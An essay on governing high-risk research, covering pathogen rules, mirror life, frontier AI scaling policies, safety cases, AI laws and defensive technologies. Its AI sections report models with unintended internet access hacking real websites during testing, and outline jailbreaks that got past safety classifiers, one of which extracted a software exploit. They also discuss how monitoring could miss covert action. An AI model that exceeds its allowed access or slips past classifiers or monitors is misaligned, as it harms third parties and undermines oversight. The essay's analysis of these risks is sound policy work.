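Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, called the policy the first explicit ban on research that could endanger American lives. Some people who had wanted tighter rules were less sure. Lipsitch told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the ways officials might carry out the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall, a Johns Hopkins biosecurity expert, thought the policy was meant "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. She also pointed out that scientists often do an experiment because they can't predict what it will produce.

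The American Society for Microbiology (2026) objected that the definitions were broad, the penalties were high and the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research was ambiguous. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research into detecting and treating disease. Better facilities would reduce accidents, but they would not stop others from copying a published method.

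The critics' best evidence is the projects suspended in 2025. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of Reardon's article, puts their number at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. Other suspended projects studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly. If officials keep reading the rules this way, the ban will slow work on existing diseases and do little to prevent new ones.

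The policy could still be applied sensibly. A footnote allows officials to weigh a project's contribution to drugs and vaccines against the harm it might do, although the introduction says that some research should not happen "in any circumstance". Detailed guidance with examples could explain how to reconcile the two. By September, two biosafety specialists, David Gillum and Rebecca Moritz, were collecting suggestions for such guidance from other scientists, according to the Pandora Report (2026).

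Officials had planned for the policy to take effect in mid-November. The deadlines, counted from July 20, were October 18 for the national board and November 17 for the agencies' guidance, and institutions have until January 16, 2027 to set up their own committees. The agencies seem to have missed their deadline for the guidance. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, still listed the policy as a future change and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance.

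This delay matters most to the suspended projects. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says they must stay suspended until both the guidance and the review board exist. When it was published, some had been on hold for well over a year, much longer than the halt Berg and his colleagues requested in 1974, and their scientists still had no board to hear their case.

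NIH also wants to replace the rules that came out of Asilomar. Those rules apply to recombinant and synthetic DNA, so they don't cover unmodified pathogens such as the SARS virus that escaped from laboratories in 2003 and 2004. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed covering natural human pathogens, toxins and genetically modified organisms, while cutting paperwork for low-risk work. The new rules would apply to all such research at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever pays for the research. Institutions would have to report every incident in the two highest levels of containment, including possible exposures, according to NIH's comparison of the old and new rules (2026). The comment period closed on October 19, and NIH had not published the final rules by late November. They would take effect six months after publication.

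### Mirror life

All of these restrictions came when someone had already done the experiment or was about to. Mirror life is a rare case in which scientists have tried to stop a technology years before anyone could build it.

Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Much of the immune system works by binding to and cutting up molecules of the usual shape, so it might barely respond to a mirror infection. The viruses that kill natural bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium.

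In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against mirror bacteria in *Science* and published a technical report of about 300 pages with their article. A mirror bacterium could not digest most natural food, but according to the report it might not starve, because some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness and certain bacteria can live on them. It remains uncertain whether a mirror bacterium would find enough of these nutrients inside a human body to cause disease, and the only conclusive test would be to make one. The scientists thought making one was at least a decade away.

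Some signatories gave up their own plans. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell before concluding that nobody should make one. This makes the warning more credible than one from people who had no such work to give up.

Biologists discussed mirror life in February 2025 at a meeting to mark Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, and later that year at conferences in Paris and Manchester. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. At the Singapore Conference on Mirror Life in September 2026, experts discussed what governments should do. The July 2026 policy already goes further than most governments have, because it counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research and so denies it federal money. No country had yet banned the work by law, according to Huxiu, and some scientists considered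 a ban premature.

Scientists disagree most about where a ban should begin. Drug developers want mirror proteins because the body breaks them down slowly. Chemists can make short ones directly, but long ones take enormous effort. In 2022 a team led by Ting Zhu in China built a mirror enzyme from 883 building blocks by making it in pieces and joining them. A mirror ribosome, the mirror image of the machine that makes proteins in cells, would make such molecules much more easily. It would also be one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to build.

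A ban on only whole organisms would allow all of this chemistry, as the American policy appears to do. Supporters can point out that a ribosome in a test tube cannot reproduce or infect anyone, but a narrow ban would give governments less warning. Suppose that a mirror ribosome would take five years to build and a living cell another five. Under the narrow ban, governments might learn of a violation only when the organism already exists. A ban that also covered mirror ribosomes would give them five years to respond, but patients might lose useful drugs.

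Ordinary research is also making mirror bacteria easier to build. Editing cannot turn a natural bacterium into a mirror one, because its natural machinery makes only natural molecules, so a builder would have to start from non-living parts. A team at the University of Minnesota has now built a cell this way, using molecules of the usual handedness. An announcement in the Pandora Report describes the result, SpudCell, as the first synthetic cell that can grow and reproduce. SpudCell poses none of the special dangers of mirror life, and banning such cells would end a whole field of research. But once biologists know how to assemble a living cell from chemicals, a laboratory with a full set of mirror parts could try the same method.

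Governments could delay the creation of mirror organisms without banning either synthetic cells or mirror drugs. A mirror genome would have to be hundreds of thousands of letters long, whereas a drug developer needs only short pieces of mirror DNA. Suppliers could sell short pieces without restriction and report anyone who tried to order or assemble long ones.

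## Rules on training and releasing advanced AI

Scientists can usually describe a dangerous biological experiment before they do it, so officials can forbid it in advance. AI developers, however, often don't know what a model can do until they have trained it, so most rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) are conditional. A developer defines a dangerous ability, tests each new model for it, and, if the model has it, applies safeguards chosen in advance.

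Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written their own such rules. According to Mengesha, the companies also committed to withholding a model if the required safeguards were not ready. These rules are attractive because people who disagree about whether AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if a test shows that it has. Their weakness is that each company writes and grades its own tests and decides whether to keep its promise.

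### How one company handles biological weapons

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The threshold that has mattered most in practice concerns biological weapons. A model reached this threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use such a weapon.

The simplest tests are exams. Chan and colleagues report that the best model on the Virology Capabilities Test correctly answered 43.8 per cent of questions about laboratory problems, while virologists scored 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. An exam doesn't show whether the model would help anyone, so developers also run "uplift" trials, in which some participants use the model and others use only the internet. In 2025 Anthropic asked participants to write plans for obtaining a biological weapon,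 and those using its Claude Opus 4 model scored about 2.5 times as high as those without it. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, so it applied the stricter safeguards.

Tests of AI models in 2026 gave stronger evidence that they could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on a step in designing the harmless viruses that carry gene therapies into cells, which was to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models did better than software built for protein work, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic found in its own tests that Fable 5 could give a would-be weapon maker "significant uplift".

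AI companies can change their thresholds. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critical commentary, Mowshowitz objects that the new wording considers only whether a model could replace scarce human experts, and so leaves out other routes to a weapon. He expects any leading company to change a threshold if its model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

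Anthropic has also dropped a promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, criticised the change in an exchange that appears in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary for flexibility. The change does give Anthropic more flexibility, but the promise was originally meant to remove that flexibility.

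### What novices can do with AI's help

Outside studies of uplift have produced very different results, depending partly on whether people worked at a computer or a laboratory bench. In the newest study that Chan and colleagues review, published in 2026, novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity.

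A second trial randomly assigned 153 novices to do real laboratory work with or without mid-2025 AI models. The tasks modelled parts of the process of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, though the AI group got slightly further on some intermediate steps. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

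Two earlier studies, both from 2024, found no clear benefit from using AI. OpenAI gave 100 people tasks related to creating a biological threat and found that its GPT-4 model improved their performance at most mildly, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. RAND, an American research institute, had teams plan attacks and found no significant difference between plans made with and without AI.

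One reading of these results is that AI now helps a great deal with planning and analysis but hasn't replaced hands-on laboratory skill. Some researchers dispute this and think people overstate how much that skill matters. A careful laboratory trial also takes many months to run and publish, so the best evidence describes models that developers have since replaced. The 153-person trial, though good evidence about the chatbots of mid-2025, is weak evidence about Mythos 5.

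People with more expertise than a novice are also a concern. Chan and colleagues expect someone with university-level biology to gain more from AI than a complete beginner, because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. A state weapons programme might gain less in relative terms, but a small improvement matters more when a group already has specialists and laboratories.

### One model, two levels of access

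In April 2026 Anthropic released its first Mythos-class model only to selected companies and organisations that defend computer systems, because it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a public release. A public version, Fable 5, followed in less than three months, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On the same day in June, Anthropic launched Mythos 5 for approved users, which was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed.

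The safeguards that separate the two are mostly classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request. When a classifier flags a question about biology or hacking, an older, weaker model answers instead of Fable 5. At first this happened with nearly all biology questions. In August Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier's rules, which cut these diversions by about 85 per cent but kept work such as virology and toxicology restricted. Deciding what to restrict is hard. As Constantin points out, anyone developing a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen it protects against.

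The current pair, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), works the same way. Anyone can buy Fable 5.2, while security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A false alarm therefore gives most users a slightly worse answer, so Anthropic can set the classifiers cautiously.

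People try to get past classifiers with "jailbreaks", requests worded to avoid detection. Before the June launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly any request. They found none, though Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. Even if a classifier blocks 99 per cent of attempts, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once, assuming each attempt is independent.

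The classifier therefore has to delay an attacker long enough for somebody to notice the first 99 attempts. Anthropic gave this reason in June for storing all traffic on these models for 30 days. It has since made an exception for some business customers, who can use Fable 5.2 without any stored data until Anthropic finishes a system that will run the monitoring on the customers' own computers.

Verification has a different weakness. It checks who people are and where they work, so the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters would presumably have passed.

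Tiered access also doesn't restrict models that other developers release openly. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of 57 leading AI tools for biology, in which 61.5 per cent of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers then trained it on 110 of these viruses and restored a modest ability to predict which variants of the COVID-19 virus would evade immunity. Frameworks written for a few large companies' general-purpose models don't cover tools like these.

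### Safety cases and who checks them

A model that acted harmfully by itself would be harder to catch with a filter on requests than a person asking for help with biological misuse. Developers have therefore begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic tried this in October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of its models taking misaligned actions that lead to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Misaligned actions are, roughly, those that a model's developers would find unacceptable if they fully understood them.

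Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, develops the argument into eight claims. It covers the company's models as of July 15, including one that only its own staff use. It divides the danger into misalignment that the company knows about, unknown misalignment that would show up in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each kind,

expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

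Multiplying the factors is uncontroversial, but nobody can measure them, and several depend on the first claim, that the models are unlikely to be good at covert action, such as planning something harmful without leaving signs of it in their written reasoning. Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if this one did. A shared assumption limits how much each extra safeguard helps, as with the backup arguments for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. If there were a 5 per cent chance that the assumption was wrong, and every safeguard would then fail, adding more safeguards that relied on it could never bring the chance of total failure below 5 per cent.

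Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour as reliably as the argument requires. During testing, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet on 141,006 occasions, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause one. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher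 risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

The reason a model is judged safe matters more than the judgment itself. If it is safe because it is weak, the safety argument has to be made again for each stronger successor, and will be harder to make.

METR's view was similarly mixed on the danger that AI will speed up AI research beyond anyone's ability to manage it. In May, it reviewed Anthropic's February report on this subject and concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk (METR (2026)). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk was low in July, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

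METR's October review drew only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it, though it made no redactions. Anthropic later gave six METR staff almost the same access to its systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and desks, and can no longer veto the publication of their risk analysis, as reported by 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. It can still remove confidential information. From METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers. METR published its main conclusions and described what was missing, but readers can't check much of its reasoning.

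Amodei has compared evaluators who work inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the evaluator METR is too small, that it shares a research centre with staff of AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The last point is the strongest, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

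Legal authority to inspect wouldn't be enough, because there is no agreed way to do it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing how to audit safety claims before there are settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may show only that the model learned in training to do well on them. Inspectors don't yet have a check like the one accountants use when they compare a company's books with its bank statements.

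### What the law requires

A European law and a California law now impose duties on developers of frontier AI, and a New York law will do the same when it takes effect in January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Strictest duties fall on | Models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model above 10²⁶ operations | Much the same developers as in California |
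| Main duty | Test models and reduce "systemic risks" | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
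| Can officials withdraw a model? | Yes | No | No |

The European law is by far the strongest. It requires developers to reduce the risks they find, and the European Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market. Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply. Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the law.

California's law relies mainly on public disclosure. Large developers must explain how they assess catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and they may not punish employees who report dangers. New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill that barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk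 of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to make it similar to California's.

A developer must follow the framework it publishes, so it has a reason to promise little. In the exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Calvin complains that Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its main policy and has nothing binding on the use of models inside the company. Amodei again cited flexibility. A fine of $1 million would also be small for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing.

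Congress has passed no comparable law, and much of the argument in Washington is about whether to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal them.

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the draft would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, and some state laws would have lapsed. Mowshowitz calls the draft a variation on the Frontier Act, another federal bill, and thinks it was stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden. Anthropic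 said it would rewrite the wording on state law, which it called imprecise.

A single national rule helps companies that would otherwise face fifty different ones. Whether it would improve safety depends on what replaces the state laws. Requiring proof of imminent catastrophe would be a poor fit for a danger that has never occurred, because the evidence might arrive too late to act on.

### Proposals to slow down

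None of these laws limits how fast companies can build more capable models. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if they would not. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk, who had founded a new AI company that month. No major laboratory paused. Some critics thought the letter's warnings distracted from harms already happening, and others pointed out that nobody could verify a pause.

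*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, partly answers the second criticism. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Having these tools would not commit anyone to using them, which may be why so many employees could sign.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September, days after an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require developers to assess risks, admit outside evaluators and submit to testing, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help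 build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The waiting period, the most original part, limits the pace of progress however fast AI-driven research becomes. A 60-day wait allows at most six steps to a much stronger model in a year, and a 90-day wait allows four. The law would have to measure "much stronger" from a fixed starting point, because otherwise a developer could divide one large step into several small ones that each fell short of the definition. The wait is useful only if people can learn something important about a model in two or three months.

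Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. An article in the magazine Reason argued that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Broad wording creates the same difficulty here as in the American ban on dangerous gain-of-function research, but with narrow wording officials could not act until the system was finished. The bill has not become law, and in November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

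David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies want rules that protect them from competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because inspections and risk assessments cost a small company proportionally more, and Anthropic's leaked bill shows that it does try to shape the law to suit itself. But the charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. A rule that covered only the strongest models would not affect small developers, and a compulsory wait would hurt the leading company most, because its rivals could use the time to catch up. Congress could also take the idea and write the details without the companies' help.

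Franzen (2026) raises a different objection in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. He is less worried about AI exterminating humanity than about people using it to oppress and kill one another. Pacing would do little to prevent that, since a government or company could abuse its power using a model that had passed every test.

### What starts a halt and what ends it

The US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's frontier models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of their launch in June 2026, which led Anthropic to suspend both worldwide. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) traces the decision to a jailbreak found by researchers at Amazon. The jailbreak got Fable 5 to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to supply a way of exploiting them. Anthropic replied that this revealed no ability unique to its newest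 models.

The controls lasted 19 days. Anthropic built a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and government researchers tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong". The government first let selected American operators of critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on June 30. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests from programmers.

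This halt had a specific trigger, an authority that could enforce it, and a fix that outsiders could check, but it came after release and concerned misuse by customers. The government used an export law because it had no law meant for dangerous AI, and export controls would be an awkward way to stop a company from training a model or using it internally. OpenAI's 2026 pauses covered training, but the company started and ended them itself.

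Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, Qiao and colleagues recommend that developers and governments set thresholds in advance and keep the option to roll back or shut down a system. Fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries they assessed had stable arrangements for limiting what AI systems may do and controlling their deployment.

A halt would be hardest to end when the worry is that a model might escape human control. Developers can test whether a jailbreak works, but nobody has a test that would show a model's aims to be safe. A 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute proposed banning superintelligence until it had strong public support and scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe. Opinion polls can measure public support, but scientists have disagreed about safety for decades, so a halt on those terms could last indefinitely. Companies and rival countries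 would press harder to end it the longer it lasted.

Mengesha proposes settling as much as possible before an emergency. AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans for particular emergencies in a register kept by a public authority. Each plan would state what would trigger action and what the filer would then do. Filers might also post a bond, which they would lose if the trigger occurred and they did nothing. A company would find it harder to move a threshold after crossing it if the original were on file and a bond were at stake. Someone would still have to decide whether the company had crossed the threshold. METR, which had more access to Anthropic than any other outsider, could say only that it was plausible.

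## Developing protective technologies first

A halt on AI training or a ban on dangerous experiments protects people only while everyone who could do the work obeys it. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom doubted that governments could fully enforce a ban on any profitable technology, and he proposed influencing the order in which technologies arrive. This approach, which he called differential technological development, means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. In biology, he wanted more work on vaccines, drugs, protective gear and sensors, and as little as possible on weapons.

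The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if people eventually invent everything possible. Suppose that a technology for starting pandemics arrives in ten years and a reliable defence in fifteen, and that each year in between carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe before the defence arrives is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent. Developing the defence three years sooner, or the dangerous technology three years later, would cut this to 4 per cent. Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development* that people had no strong reason to invent ocean-going ships before vaccines. He thinks the opposite order would have prevented massive epidemics in the Americas.

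*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes technologies that increase risk from three kinds that reduce it. Several of the examples below are Sandberg's.

| Kind | How it reduces risk | Example in biology | Example in computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Modifies the dangerous technology | A weak point built into a virus under study | Training that makes an AI system less likely to deceive people |
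| Defensive technology | Limits the harm without modifying the dangerous technology | Vaccines and respirators | Encryption that quantum computers can't break |
| Substitute technology | Provides similar benefits with less risk | Vaccines for wild animals that don't spread by themselves | A specialised AI tool in place of a general-purpose model |

A safety technology works only if the owner of the dangerous technology uses it. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with locks that needed a code, but Sandberg notes that the military resented them and may have set the codes to all zeros. Defensive technologies don't need the owner's cooperation, so they are more useful against malicious people.

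### Cleaner indoor air

Many of the viruses most likely to cause a pandemic spread through indoor air, so cleaning that air would help even against a pathogen nobody had identified. If a sick person releases virus at a steady rate, the amount in well-mixed air is inversely proportional to the rate at which ventilation, filters or light remove it. Raising that rate from the equivalent of 2 air changes an hour to 12 would cut the amount by five-sixths, though it would help less at close range.

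Ordinary germicidal lamps can hurt skin and eyes, so installers point them at the ceiling. Far-ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, barely penetrates the skin or the eye, so it can shine on people directly. The clinical trial registration *Far-UVC Light Devices in Long-term Care Facilities to Reduce Infections (UVCinLTCs)* cites preliminary data in which this light inactivated 90 per cent of human coronaviruses in 8 minutes and almost all in 25. The lamps also produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs.

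Results in care homes have been much less impressive. ASCP's *Germicidal UV Lights In Common Areas Of Long-Term Elder Care Facilities* (2025) summarises an Australian trial of ceiling-facing lamps. Residents had 3.81 infections per zone in each six-week period with the lamps on and 4.17 with them off, a 9 per cent difference that could have been due to chance. A secondary analysis that pooled the whole study found 0.32 fewer infections a week. Shoubridge and Rogers, who worked on the trial, call the reduction significant in *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care* (2026). But the Harvard researcher Michael Klompas concluded that air cleaning has so far had "a limited impact on preventing infections", according to Facilities Dive.

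Portable filters did no better in their largest real-world trial, which found no difference in care-home infections, according to AirQualityNews' *Air filters fail to reduce infections in care homes, trial finds*.

These disappointing results may be due more to where people catch infections than to the equipment. If a share *s* of transmission happens where a defence operates, and the defence blocks a share *e* of it, the defence prevents *s* × *e* of the total. If a fifth of transmission took place in common rooms, lamps that blocked half of it there would prevent only 10 per cent of the total.

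Stopping an epidemic takes far more than that. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, *s* × *e* must exceed two-thirds. Lamps that blocked 90 per cent of transmission where they were installed would have to cover the places where 74 per cent of all transmission happens, which would probably include people's homes. No country has come close to installing them on that scale.

Better evidence may come from France. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a trial with 848 lamps in 12 nursing homes. Some lamps have hidden filters that block the ultraviolet light, so nobody can tell which ones work. The trial's second winter ended in April 2026. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Danish trial of far-ultraviolet light that also covered 12 homes. Only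 two of them had lamps, one in its common rooms and the other in both common rooms and bedrooms, so any difference might be due to the homes themselves. The paper lists UV Medico, which sells such lamps, among its authors' affiliations.

### Respirators

A well-fitted respirator also works against unknown airborne pathogens. The American N95 standard requires a filter to stop at least 95 per cent of the particles that are hardest to catch.

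Trials of masks mostly measure whether people wear them. In a Bangladeshi trial with more than 340,000 adults, free masks and encouragement raised proper mask-wearing from 13 to 42 per cent, and symptomatic COVID-19 infections fell by about 9 per cent. In another trial, 9.3 per cent of health workers given N95 respirators caught COVID-19, compared with 10.5 per cent of those given medical masks. That difference was too small to be conclusive, and the workers could have caught the virus at home. Although no trial could test this, people would probably wear respirators more carefully if a disease killed half the people it infected.

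Respirators are cheap compared with the damage a pandemic does. Reusable rubber respirators for 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion, at about $30 each, while America's national medical stockpile had a budget of about $1 billion in 2024. Few governments, if any, hold enough for their whole essential workforce. Stockpiles also need maintenance. CIDRAP's *Washable, light-chargeable air filter shows promise for masks and air purifiers* explains that many filters rely on an electrical charge that gradually fades.

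People put on respirators only after an alarm, so respirators depend on outbreak detection. Lamps and ventilation that run all the time protect people even before anyone detects an outbreak, which makes them especially valuable against a pathogen with a long incubation period.

### Vaccines in 100 days

Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genome, and the first volunteer received a dose about nine weeks later. But Britain, the first country to authorise a fully tested vaccine, did so only after 326 days. In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international funder of vaccines, and the British government set a target of having a vaccine ready for use within 100 days of identifying a new pathogen.

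Most of the work would have to happen before the pathogen appeared. Scientists would develop prototype vaccines for each of about 25 virus families that infect people, and test the underlying technology for safety. Factories and trial sites would stand ready. When a new virus appeared, developers would insert its genetic sequence into the nearest prototype. COVID-19 vaccines came quickly partly because research on the related MERS virus had shown how to stabilise the protein that the vaccines use. A model from Imperial College London estimated that meeting the target in 2020 would have prevented about eight million more deaths.

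Preparation has already saved time against a known disease. When Marburg virus broke out in Rwanda in 2024, health workers began receiving an experimental vaccine within ten days because a candidate already existed. But an engineered pathogen might not resemble any prototype, or its designer might have chosen changes that defeat vaccines. Designing a vaccine quickly also doesn't guarantee that it will work, and there is still no HIV vaccine after more than 40 years.

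Even a vaccine that met the target might arrive too late if it were the only defence. An outbreak that had reached 2,000 infections and doubled every week would reach 40 million after 100 days. If respirators, cleaner air and other measures stretched the doubling time to four weeks, it would reach about 24,000 in the same time. A fast vaccine therefore protects many more people if a country also has physical defences.

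*Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) proposes an even faster response, using AI models to design treatments on demand and a national network of factories that could switch to emergency production within days. Nobody has built such a network, and doctors would still need evidence that a new treatment was safe. The American government moved away from faster responses in 2025 when it cancelled mRNA vaccine work.

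### Repairing software and funding AI safety

Software can be easier to defend than people, because a developer can repair the same flaw in every copy. For years programmers have used fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until it crashes, to find flaws far faster than they could unaided. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan observe in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that although these tools were freely available to attackers, the tools mainly helped defenders, who had better access to the systems they were testing.

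AI can also write fixes for software flaws. In an August 2025 competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, automated systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to its April 2026 model to find and fix flaws in software already in use.

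A repair protects nobody until people install it. Suppose attackers take 300 days on average to discover a particular flaw, and a hospital takes 30 days to install the repair. The chance that they discover the flaw during those 30 days is 1 − e^(−30/300), or about 10 per cent. If AI made attackers ten times faster and the hospital still took 30 days, the chance would rise to 63 per cent. For this kind of reason, Kapoor and Narayanan worry most about hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is also becoming integral to American infrastructure faster than operators can protect against the risks it brings.

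Safety research is the protective technology against AI systems escaping control, and it has to keep pace with AI's abilities. Companies can promise this research more easily than they can deliver it. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had at the time to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It dissolved the team within a year, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to "societal resilience", though the foundation's October 2025 announcement divided that sum between AI resilience and medical research.

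### Defence instead of restriction

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, turned this idea into a political programme called defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", in 2023. He thinks people can live freely without a powerful ruler to protect them only where defence is easier than attack, as in Switzerland's mountains. He therefore favours clean air, fast vaccines and secure software over restrictions that need a strong central authority, making his programme a direct alternative to Bostrom's Panopticon. But in January 2025 he accepted that defence might not be enough against superintelligence and suggested, as a last resort, a way to cut the world's AI computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

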